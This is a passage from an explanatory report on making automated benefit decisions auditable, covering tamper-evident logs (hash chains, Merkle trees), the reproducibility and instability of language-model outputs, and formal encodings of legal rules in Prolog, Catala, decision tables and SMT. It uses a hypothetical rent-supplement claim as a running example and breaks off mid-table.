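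Provenance records can also be used to generate the text of a decision letter. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes work with a credit-rating agency and a local education authority that allocates school places. Every year, parents call the authority to ask why their child missed their first choice. The researchers' software converts the decision system's logs into a graph, extracts the facts an explanation needs and turns them into sentences with conventional text-generation software. The researchers rejected generative AI because legally required explanations must be precise and not misleading. Developing an explanation took as little as two hours per sentence.

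### Hash chains

A record is weak evidence if the agency can edit it without detection. An official who discovers the city's mistake might change "dependent child: yes" to "no" before an auditor arrives. Cryptography can expose the change, although it cannot stop someone who controls the computer from making it.

The basic tool is a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

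In a *hash chain*, each hash depends on the one before it:

`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)`

Here `e_i` is the entry at position i, `H` is the hash function, `h_(i-1)` is the previous hash, and `||` means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous hash. Suppose Ana's file has three entries, for the facts, the refusal and the notice:

1. The system computes `h_1` from the starting value and the facts, `h_2` from `h_1` and the refusal, and `h_3` from `h_2` and the notice. It stores each hash beside its entry.
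2. The official changes the facts to remove the child.
3. An auditor recomputes `h_1` from the altered facts and finds that it does not match the stored value.
4. If the official has replaced `h_1` as well, the mismatch moves to `h_2`, because the system computed the stored `h_2` from the original `h_1`. Replacing `h_2` moves the mismatch to `h_3`.

The official can get round this by recomputing every hash to the end of the chain, which takes a computer seconds even for a long log. The only defence is to keep a copy of the latest hash, called the *head*, where the official cannot reach it. If the city sends the head to an ombudsman every night, a rewritten chain will not match the ombudsman's copy.

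Cutting entries off the end is even simpler. *PerceptFence* (2026), a paper on AI assistants that view a user's screen, reports that its chain check passes on a log with the latest entries missing, and on an empty log, because no remaining link is broken. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this is true only if the auditor has an outside copy of the head.

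### Merkle trees

Hash chains are also inefficient for checking one entry in a large log, because the auditor has to work through every entry between it and a trusted hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that proving a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain. The paper's prototype needed only 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a tree.

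The design builds on the *Merkle tree*. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a similar tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains. This last hash, called the *root*, changes if any entry changes.

Suppose a log has eight entries and Ana's refusal is the third. She can prove that it belongs to the log with three hashes from the city:

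1. Ana hashes her refusal.
2. The city gives her the hash of entry 4. She joins it to her own and hashes the pair.
3. The city gives her the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. She joins it to her result and hashes again, which covers entries 1 to 4.
4. The city gives her the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She joins and hashes once more, and the result should equal the published root.

Each extra hash doubles the number of entries that the proof can cover, so a proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Ana sees only these hashes, not other people's claims.

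A related proof shows that a log has only grown. An auditor who has yesterday's and today's roots asks the city for a list of hashes, at most 21 for a log of this size, and uses them to rebuild both. If both match, all of yesterday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

The city could still cheat by keeping two logs, showing Ana the one with the refusal and the ombudsman the one without it. Each log would pass every test on its own. Laurie and colleagues warn of this attack, but their specification doesn't cover the remedy. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors compare the signed values they have received, or that the operator publish the values in a place where everyone sees the same ones.

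### AuditWeave and the cost of recording

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source Python library that combines provenance links with a hash chain. The library records six types of event: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, an inference by a model, a decision, and an attestation, in which a human signs off on an earlier event. Each event links to the ones it depends on. In Ana's case, the payslip would be a source, the model's reading of it an inference, and the refusal a decision. Given the refusal, the library lists all the evidence behind it in order and reports whether the hash chain is intact.

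Nakrani ran timing tests on a single processor core. Recording an event took 22.42 microseconds, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds needed to add plain data to an unprotected list. That is still small compared with a language-model call, which usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the length of the log.

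Nakrani tested detection by tampering with 2,000 freshly built logs. The test program edited an event in 500 of them, swapped two events in another 500, deleted one in another 500 and inserted a forged one in the rest, and the check caught every change. As Nakrani acknowledges, this follows from how a hash chain works, so the experiment mainly shows that the code has no obvious bugs. The library cannot by itself detect an attacker who recomputes the whole chain. Nakrani's explanation of how the check catches deletions also assumes that a later event remains with a hash that no longer fits, so the result gives little assurance that the check would catch someone removing the end of the log.

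Records can also be lost without any tampering. If the program issues Ana's refusal before saving the record, a power cut in between leaves a refusal with no record. Beshane measured how much longer it takes to save first. The median time to issue a decision was 141.9 microseconds when the computer could finish writing to disk later, and 16.0 milliseconds when the program had to wait for the disk. The slower method handled about 242 decisions a second, or roughly 20 million a day. That is far more than any city's housing office needs, so there seems little reason not to wait when deciding benefit claims.

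### What an intact log cannot prove

An entry can pass all these tests even if it was false when somebody wrote it. If the clerk had not noticed the misread payslip, the chain would have protected the false income of 480 just as well as the true one. Nakrani's guarantees assume honest recording, and Abak points out that anyone with a valid signing key can sign a false report.

The tests also cannot establish that the log is complete. An official who turns an applicant away over the phone may not create a log entry. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but at best that check covers the decisions that the operator logged.

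Evidence kept outside the log helps here. Beshane's prototype issues a signed receipt for each decision, showing whether the record had reached the disk. If Ana kept hers, she could challenge the city to produce the matching record. An auditor could also compare the number of refusals in the log with the number of refusal letters the city sent.

Crosby and Wallach argue that a log nobody examines is not tamper-evident, since an operator who knows that an entry will go unchecked can alter it without being caught. Honest mistakes also go unnoticed. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to generate millions of records, so auditors will need software that picks out anomalies. For the rent supplement, a weekly list of refusals where the rules had left a recorded fact untested would have drawn attention to the dependent children.

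The log does not show what caused a change in decisions. If refusals of students rise in February, just after version 14 comes into use, the cause may be the new rules or the start of a college term. The timing is a reason to investigate, and Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of responsibility to human judgement.

### Retention and privacy

A record detailed enough to audit also contains personal information about Ana's income, studies and family. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal content to a minimum, redacting what remains and making access to the logs auditable too. They suggest storing hashes and short summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller records under stricter access controls.

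Storing a hash instead of a document works well for a payslip, because the city can produce the payslip later and an auditor can confirm that its hash matches the one in the log. But Beshane cautions that hashing does not keep easily guessed values confidential. For a field like "dependent child", anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the value before hashing it, and to store that number securely with the original.

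Deletion is harder to reconcile with a tamper-evident log, because removing an old entry looks the same as tampering. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) offers two options. The operator can delete the entries but keep the Merkle roots and proofs, or accept a cut-off date before which nobody can check that the set of records is intact. Crosby and Wallach's tree attaches attributes to the entries, so the operator can delete only those that meet an agreed condition and prove that it deleted no others. The city could then delete claims closed more than six years ago while keeping any under appeal.

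None of these methods determines how long the city should keep the facts themselves. If the city deleted the dependent-child field after one year and discovered the missing clause after two, it could still prove that its log was intact, but it could no longer use the log to find the student parents it owes money.

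## Reproducibility: when the same case gets the same answer

Suppose the city did keep Ana's file, and an auditor reruns her claim to see whether the system produces the same refusal. This can test two properties. A system is *deterministic* if the same inputs always give the same output. A decision is *reproducible* if another party can obtain the recorded output again from the recorded materials. A deterministic program can still make decisions that nobody can reproduce, for example if the city has deleted the version of the rules it used in March.

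### Four meanings of "the same answer"

People who ask for consistent decisions may want any of four things:

- *Bit-identical output*: two runs on the same input give the same text, down to the last character.
- *The same decision on a rerun*: the wording of the reasons may vary, but the outcome does not.
- *The same decision under rewording*: the outcome survives changes that leave the meaning alone, such as "my daughter lives with me" in place of "I have a dependent child".
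- *The same treatment of like cases*: two people whose legally relevant facts match get the same outcome, although their names, letters and documents differ.

Bit-identical output guarantees the same decision on a rerun, but it guarantees nothing about reworded cases or other claimants. The program that lacks clause 3 refuses Ana every time. It also gives the same answer to a student without children, whose case the law treats differently.

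To test whether a system treats like cases alike, someone must first decide which differences matter legally. The city could then change one fact at a time in Ana's file. Changing her name should not affect the outcome, but removing her child from the file should turn a grant into a refusal.

### Replaying an old decision under the old rules

The auditor can run Ana's claim on today's system, which is *re-execution*, or under the rules and model in force on 9 March, which is *historical replay*. Replay on version 14 refuses her the supplement, which confirms that the record is accurate. Re-execution on version 15 grants it, which shows that the city has fixed the fault. With only today's system, the auditor would get a result that contradicts the recorded refusal and could not tell whether the rules had changed or somebody had falsified the record.

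*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a control layer for AI agents that supports both. Like Beshane's design, it ties every decision to a hash of the rules, but it also treats the evaluation time as an input. Suppose the city accepts payslips up to three months old. If a replay in December took the date from the computer's clock, it would reject the payslip that Ana sent in March.

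Agencies also need old rules for their own work, because they often decide backdated claims and appeals. Suppose the law raises the income limit from 400 to 420 on 1 July, and the city codes the change as version 16. In September, a review officer reconsiders a March claim from a student parent with an income of 410. Version 16 would wrongly grant the supplement for March, when the limit was still 400. Version 14 has the right limit, but it would wrongly refuse a student parent with an income of 390, because it doesn't apply clause 3, which was already law in March.

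For March claims, the officer needs the old limit together with clause 3. Version 15 happens to have both, although the city did not use it until 20 April. The officer cannot tell this from the version number, which only shows when the city ran the rules. For every coded rule, the city therefore has to store both the period when it ran the rule and the period when the law applied. The record can then show that version 15 corrected an old mistake and that version 16 followed a change in the law.

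A rule's publication date can mislead in the same way. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues keep it separate from the date the rule takes effect. If the legislature published the new limit in May, a system that always used the latest text would apply it two months early.

The city can also test a new version before using it by rerunning stored claims under the new rules and listing every outcome that changes. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call this list a "decision diff". For version 15, it should contain the student parents within the income limit whom version 14 refused, and nobody else. A childless student on the list would point to a coding error.

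### When a vendor withdraws the model

The city can easily keep its old rules because they are a small program, but a vendor's language model is harder to keep. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it may give as little as two weeks' notice for preview models. The August 2025 release of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months later. An appeal or a dispute about overpaid benefits can last longer than that.

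Other vendors give less warning before retiring a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API, the interface through which other software calls the model, on 30 November. Afane and colleagues used that model in their tests on Colorado unemployment claims, so its retirement will make those tests hard to repeat.

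A provider can also change the model behind a name without changing the name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company updated the model behind `chat-latest` on 24 November 2026, so an auditor who had only that name could not tell which model to replay.

OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Or the city could choose an open-weight model, which it can download and store. Neither option helps with a decision the city has already made using a model that is no longer available.

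The easiest precaution is to save the model's output when it is produced. In Ana's case, the model only extracted facts, and the program applied the rules. An auditor can run version 14 on the saved facts and check those facts against her letter without using the model. If the model had proposed the refusal itself, the saved output would show what it proposed. But nobody could find out whether it would have proposed that again, or whether mentioning the child earlier in the file would have changed its answer.

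An *agent*, a language model that also calls other programs and acts on their replies, has more parts that can vary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, list the points where variation enters and what a replay needs at each. Applied to the rent supplement, their list looks like this:

| Where runs can differ | Example | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words | The software picks each word partly by chance | The same model, input and settings, and the same sequence of random numbers |
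| Computation on the server | Other people's requests change how the server does its sums | Control of the server; a fixed random seed usually does not help |
| The model's input | A search finds a newer policy manual | The saved input, including the retrieved text |
| Control software | A slow reply triggers a second attempt | The same software version, validation rules and timing |
| Outside data | Ana has left college since March | The saved replies from other systems |

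The difficulty with computation on the server is the least intuitive, because it persists even when the software leaves nothing to chance.

### Why a language model varies at temperature zero

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then chooses one. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text, but in practice it often does not.

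The explanation begins with how computers add. They store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a limited number of digits and a scale. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, illustrates this with three digits: 1230 + 23.4 is 1253.4, which the computer has to store as 1250. Because it rounds after each step, the order of the steps can change the result:

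`(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0`

`0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1`

Here `1e20` is 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first calculation, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that rounding removes the 0.1.

Rounding alone would not make a model's answers vary, since a computer could add numbers in the same order every time. The calculations that a model uses to produce text generally give identical results when repeated on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same result each time. It was testing the common explanation that models vary because a GPU's parallel processors may finish their work in an unpredictable order.

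The differences come from the load on the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and add up the partial results. The size of the batch can therefore change the order of addition. If the city sends Ana's file at a busy time and again at midnight, the model may compute slightly different probabilities, even though the file is the same.

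Such a small difference usually has no effect, because the same token remains the most probable, but it can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model completing a list of ingredients, with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. A tiny numerical shift can put "butter" first. The model then continues from "butter", and the rest of the recipe may be different.

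Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a near tie between "eligible" and "ineligible" could give the same case different outcomes.

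### Making the output repeat

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the GPU routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on batch size. One routine handles *attention*, the step in which the model draws on earlier text. To combine 1,000 earlier positions, ordinary software might split them into four groups of 250, or more or fewer groups, depending on how many cores are free. The new routine always uses groups of 256 and puts any remainder in a smaller group, so it splits the same positions into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these *batch-invariant* routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

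Deterministic inference is slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, the server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its ordinary settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a smaller average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a program for running language models on a server.

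Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM-42* that this approach slows every request even when only a few need deterministic answers. In their test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SGLang produced 931 tokens a second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

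Their alternative lets the server work at full speed and corrects the few tokens that vary:

1. **Decode.** The model generates several dozen tokens in the ordinary way, in a batch of any size.
2. **Verify.** The same model processes those tokens again, always in a group of the same fixed size, so the order of addition never changes.
3. **Release.** If the two passes agree, the server sends the tokens to the user.
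4. **Roll back.** If they disagree, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, puts the verified token in the disputed place, and discards everything after it. The model then continues from there.

Suppose the fast pass writes "a full-time student and therefore excluded", but the check gives "with" in place of "and". The server keeps "a full-time student with" and generates the rest again. It also replaces the intermediate results it saved during the fast pass, since small errors in them could affect later tokens.

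Checking is relatively fast, because a model can process many known tokens at once but has to generate new ones in sequence. With one deterministic request among eleven, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, close to the ordinary speed. When every request needed a deterministic answer, the server had to regenerate at most 10.97% of the tokens in any of the eight workloads. In a separate test, checking tokens in groups of 32 led to 6.81% extra generation, compared with 46.41% for groups of 256, because one mismatch discards everything that follows it in the group. Gond and colleagues tested only one small model, so the overhead could be different for a larger one.

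Agencies that run their own models can already turn on batch-invariant routines. *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for this feature in the widely used serving program vLLM, describes it as a beta that may reduce performance. The developers have tested it on open-weight models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option, which is off by default. To replay a case years later, an agency would also have to keep the old software and a compatible GPU, because, as Thinking Machines Lab notes, a different version of either can change the numbers.

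Commercial APIs offer weaker guarantees of repeatability. OpenAI makes only a "best effort" to repeat an output when the seed is fixed, and Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" on its service even when the seed and the reported server configuration both match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that OpenAI had deprecated the seed setting in one interface and left it out of a newer one.

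The usual advice to set the temperature to zero no longer works everywhere. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 fails if the developer changes the temperature from its default, and the company's release notes list the same error for Claude Haiku 5.5. An agency that uses such a service has little choice but to save the outputs. A solver avoids these difficulties because it is deterministic by design, deriving answers from formal rules by fixed logical steps.

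### Unstable answers to legal questions

Varied wording in a model's answers would matter little if the legal conclusion stayed the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether the conclusion is stable. They used 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. The researchers then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times with identical text and the temperature set to zero.

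A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. For GPT-4o and Gemini, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions produced only an occasional answer for the other party. Twenty runs can miss instability. If a model gives the less common answer 5% of the time, it will appear stable in about 36% of such tests (0.95^20).

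A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in either. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to each argument. One question depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and the models' answers were sometimes yes and sometimes no. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that another run might produce the opposite answer.

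Claude 3.5 was much more stable than GPT-4o but about equally accurate. Claude 3.5 agreed with the real courts 53% of the time, and GPT-4o 54%. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, so an agency could not reliably use one model to find the questions that another would answer inconsistently.

These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday benefit claims. The researchers chose cases that had divided experienced judges, and vendors have since replaced all three models. The experiment is more relevant to discretionary decisions, such as whether an applicant is a "fit and proper person", where sound arguments can support either outcome.

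Even modest instability means unequal treatment. Suppose a model approves a certain claim in 90% of runs, and two people submit identical claims. If the runs are independent, the chance that one person succeeds and the other fails is:

`(0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.18`

If a model approves a given case in 90% of independent runs, two people with that same case would get different outcomes 18% of the time, for no legal reason. In general, the chance of different outcomes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of approval. It is about 2% when the model approves 99% of the time and 42% when it approves 70% of the time.

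### When the wording changes

Deterministic software would remove that 18%, but only for claims with identical text. Two people in the same circumstances rarely write the same letter, and city staff may phrase their questions to the model differently.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes to study the effect of phrasing on models' answers. In one, a policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages a satellite navigation unit in the car. The researchers asked 15 models in nine different ways whether the policy covered the loss. Some versions used "yes or no", some used "no or yes", some offered options A and B, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement.

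The model reached the same conclusion under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" rather than relying on a single sampled reply. They warn that an interested party could go "prompt shopping", trying different wordings until the model gives the answer that party wants.

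Some of the nine wordings were hard even for people, such as one that asked whether the model disagrees that someone is *not* covered. But after the researchers removed the four wordings that most often produced odd answers, the models were still unanimous in only 33% of cases. GPT-4 did better than most, giving the same answer under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes.

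Most of the models were small, and the newest dated from 2024. The researchers also chose models with little or no training beyond basic instruction-following, to test a claim by some judges and scholars about what models learn from large amounts of text. The results therefore don't give an error rate for a current commercial model, but an agency could use the same method on its own system by rewording a sample of real files and counting how many outcomes change.

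That count isn't enough on its own, because a program that refused every applicant would pass any test of rewording. Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question, and Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock. So the agency also has to change facts that should matter and check that the outcome changes with them.

### Sampling many times and recording one result

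Joshi and colleagues oppose making deterministic output the default. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that a system that always returns the same one hides the rest. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers paraphrased or reordered them. Rare dangerous answers appeared only when the researchers sampled many times.

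The argument is persuasive for benefit decisions. Suppose the model approves Ana's claim in 90% of runs. If the city makes the model deterministic and it approves her, staff will not see how close it came to refusing her. Another parent, Ben, has the same circumstances but words his letter differently, and the model may refuse him every time he applies. His result would then depend on how he happened to word his letter, rather than on chance differences between runs. Joshi and colleagues also observe that determinism lets people reuse any weakness they discover. A claimant who found a phrase that always secured approval could pass it on to others.

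They distinguish bitwise determinism from two weaker goals. *Distributional reproducibility* means that repeated sampling produces each answer in the same proportion, and *semantic stability* means that the meaning or outcome stays the same even if the text varies. They would put both ahead of identical text, though they accept that identical text is valuable for debugging and some audits.

An agency can measure the model's uncertainty and still have a result that an auditor can replay. In SGLang's deterministic mode, different seeds give varied answers, but the same seed always gives the same answer. The city could therefore proceed as follows:

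1. It asks the model about a claim 20 times, with seeds 1 to 20.
2. If at least 19 answers agree, the system proposes that outcome to an official.
3. Otherwise, the official decides the claim without a proposal and sees how the answers were divided.
4. The city records the seeds, all 20 answers and the rule for combining them.

An auditor who has the same model, software and type of GPU can repeat the whole procedure and get the same result. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the auditor can still apply the combining rule to the saved answers.

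A majority vote would take less computation but be less informative. If each run has a 90% chance of approving the claim, a vote of five independent runs approves it about 99% of the time, which cuts the share of identical pairs with different outcomes from 18% to about 1.7%. But the vote hides the model's uncertainty again unless the city records whether it was 5–0 or 3–2. It also doesn't correct an error that all the runs share. If the search step supplies the old manual without clause 3 every time, the model may well refuse Ana in all 20 runs, and the city will see no disagreement to investigate.

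## Formal intermediate representations: legal rules a machine can run

For the rent supplement, the city could avoid sampling a model altogether. The three clauses are simple enough for a solver, which works by fixed logical steps but cannot process a statute's ordinary language. It needs a *formal intermediate representation*, a version of the rules and facts that comes between the legal text and the decision and is written in a language with exact meaning. The name comes from compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Most first convert the code into an intermediate form that is easier to analyse.

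Benefit rules written in Python are also formal, in the sense that every instruction has a fixed effect, but people normally run Python only from facts to outcome. If the same rules are written as logical statements, a solver can also search from outcomes back to facts, for example to look for a set of facts on which two clauses conflict. Languages designed for law also keep the statute's exceptions as exceptions, so a lawyer can compare the code with the text more easily.

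### From the British Nationality Act to the French tax code

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. They translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules. Under the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom is a British citizen if a parent was a citizen or was settled there at the time of the birth. The Prolog rule has nearly the same structure, with a conclusion followed by its conditions.

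Other provisions were harder to express in logic. The Act presumes that an abandoned newborn found in the country was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown", so a document that turns up later can undo the conclusion. But in classical logic, adding a fact never removes anything already proved. Much of the later work on formal legal languages has dealt with how to handle exceptions.

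France's tax authority, the DGFiP, computes each taxpayer's tax with M, a custom formal language that dates from 1990. The tax code it has to apply is about 3,500 pages long, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), a research agenda for the two fields. The DGFiP has published the M code, so anybody can see what the program computes, but the code doesn't show which parts of the law it implements. *Catala* (2022), an article in a French computing bulletin, gives an example of an expression for which it is "mission impossible" to find the corresponding article of law without being inside the programmer's head.

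Researchers have since replaced part of this machinery with Mlang, an open-source compiler for M. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* describes how they reverse-engineered the exact meaning of M and validated Mlang against the DGFiP's private tests. Mlang also eliminated the need for the old system's workarounds, which programmers had written by hand in the C programming language. The paper reports that the DGFiP was officially moving its production system to Mlang.

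Mlang gives the DGFiP a better way to run its existing code. Catala, a language from some of the same researchers, addresses the missing link between code and law. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced it in *Catala* (2021). A Catala file contains the text of the statute, with the code for each article beside the text it implements. The compiler translates this code into ordinary programming languages. The researchers used F*, a tool for computer-checked proofs, to prove the central steps of that translation correct.

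Catala has been tried on sections of the US tax code and on French family benefits. COHUBICOL's *Catala*, an outside assessment by a research project on computational law, notes that the family-benefits program gave the same amounts as the state's online calculator. The evidence that lawyers can read Catala is weaker, since it comes from an informal test with 18 students. A later program for French housing benefits was 10,000 lines long, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of @catala-lang/french-law*, a copy of the project's release notes.

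The production change that researchers have documented at the DGFiP is the move to Mlang, though the DGFiP may well be trying Catala out. The documentation for Catala 1.0.0, on OCaml's *package catala* page, describes it as a research project from Inria, France's national computer science institute, with an unstable compiler. It mentions no agency that uses Catala to decide real cases. OCaml's page for version 1.1.0 repeats the disclaimer.

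### Ana's case as a logic program

In Prolog, the rent-supplement law could look like this:

```
qualifies(P) :- resident(P), income(P, I), I =< 400, \+ excluded(P).
excluded(P)  :- full_time_student(P), \+ exempt(P).
exempt(P)    :- full_time_student(P), dependent_child(P).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "it cannot be shown that". P stands for any person and I for an income. The lines correspond to clauses 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Ana's file supplies four facts:

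```
resident(ana).
income(ana, 380).
full_time_student(ana).
dependent_child(ana).
```

An official enters the question `qualifies(ana)`. The solver looks for a rule that could establish it, then tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in turn, going as deep as necessary. If the software keeps the successful steps, the result is a *derivation trace*, the list of rules and facts that the solver used to reach the answer:

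```
1. resident(ana)             fact (application form)
2. income(ana, 380)          fact (payslip)
3. 380 =< 400                arithmetic, from 2
4. full_time_student(ana)    fact (college letter)
5. dependent_child(ana)      fact (covering letter)
6. exempt(ana)               clause 3, from 4 and 5
7. not excluded(ana)         clause 2 does not apply, because of 6
8. qualifies(ana)            clause 1, from 1, 3 and 7
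```

Simple template software can turn the trace into a letter, with a fixed sentence for each rule and blanks for the facts:

> You qualify for the rent supplement. You live in the city, and your payslip shows a weekly income of 380, which is within the limit of 400 (clause 1). Your college letter shows that you study full time. Clause 2 normally excludes full-time students, but you are exempt because you have a dependent child (clause 3).

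Each statement in the letter comes from a numbered step, so a reviewer can trace any phrase to a clause or a document. To meet the standard of the Ombudsman's guide, the city would also have to explain how it weighed any conflicting evidence and, if the decision had gone against Ana, how she could challenge it.

Refusals are harder to explain. A Prolog program rejects a claim when every attempt to prove it fails, so the software has to record failed attempts as well as successful ones. A student with no children would get a short explanation, because there is only one way to qualify for the rent supplement, and it fails at clause 2. If a statute had twenty ways to qualify, a full explanation would have to cover twenty failures, most of them irrelevant to the applicant.

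The sign `\+` can also produce a wrong decision when a fact is missing. If the application form does not ask about children, the fact on line 5 is absent and the solver cannot show that Ana is exempt. It then concludes that clause 2 excludes her and refuses the claim. Afane and colleagues measured the same error in language models, which decided against claimants whose files were incomplete, but this deterministic program makes it every time the fact is missing. The city can prevent the error by storing each answer as an explicit yes or no and stopping the program when neither is on file.

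### Other ways to write the rule

Prolog is one of several possible forms. They differ in what they express easily and in who can check them:

| Form | What it expresses well | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic program | Chains of if-then rules, and the steps that led to an answer | Programmers; lawyers with some training |
| Default logic, as in Catala | General rules with layers of exceptions | Lawyers and programmers working side by side |
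| Decision table | A few conditions and every combination of them | Almost anyone, while the table is small |
| Constraints for an SMT solver | Questions about all possible cases at once, including sums and dates | Specialists |

*Default logic* treats a rule as valid unless an exception displaces it. In Catala, a programmer can give the same item several definitions, each with its own condition, and state which one takes priority if more than one applies. This matches how legislatures draft, with a base rule in one article and exceptions in later ones. It does not make the translation automatic, though. A programmer might write the rent supplement in simplified form as:

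```
qualifies: yes if income <= 400                            (clause 1)
    exception: no if full-time student                     (clause 2)
        exception: yes if full-time student with a child   (clause 3)
```

This program wrongly grants the supplement to a student parent who earns 900 a week, even though it looks like a faithful copy and gives Ana the right answer. The parent meets the condition of the innermost exception, which has the highest priority, so the program never applies the income limit. Clause 3 only lifts the exclusion in clause 2 and does not give anyone the supplement. The programmer should define "excluded" separately, as the Prolog version does, and attach clause 3 to that definition.

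A *decision table* makes this kind of mistake harder to miss:

| Income at most 400 | Full-time student | Dependent child | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Any | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Any | Grant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Grant |

The rows cover four, two, one and one of the eight possible combinations, so the table has no gaps or overlaps. A caseworker could check this quickly. Larger tables are harder to check because each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, and twenty conditions give more than a million. A table also loses the law's structure. It doesn't show that the last row exists because of clause 3 unless someone adds a column for the source.

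*SMT* stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a set of constraints, which may include arithmetic, and looks for values that satisfy all of them. If there are none, it can often prove that. The rent supplement becomes a single formula:

`qualifies = (income ≤ 400) and (not student or child)`

The formula is compact and preserves even less of the statute's structure than the table does, but it can be used to answer a wider range of questions. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* describes a prototype that encodes the French income tax calculation for Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The researchers were interested in properties of the whole calculation, which could add to economic analysis of how the tax redistributes income. In Ana's city, an analyst could ask whether a pay rise can ever leave a claimant worse off. It can, because someone who goes from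 400 to 401 a week loses the entire supplement. The law itself causes this loss, and the council might want to know about it.

An agency can use more than one form. It could maintain the rules in Catala, where lawyers can review them, and generate constraints for a solver from the same source. If staff wrote the two versions separately, they would have to keep them consistent. Catala's release notes list work on a connection to the Z3 solver.

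### Finding faults before anyone applies

Because a solver can search all possible cases, a city can examine a draft law before any resident is affected. Suppose the council considers three separate amendments to the rent supplement, and an analyst tests each one on its own:

| Proposed amendment | What the analyst asks the solver to find | Answer |
|---|---|---|
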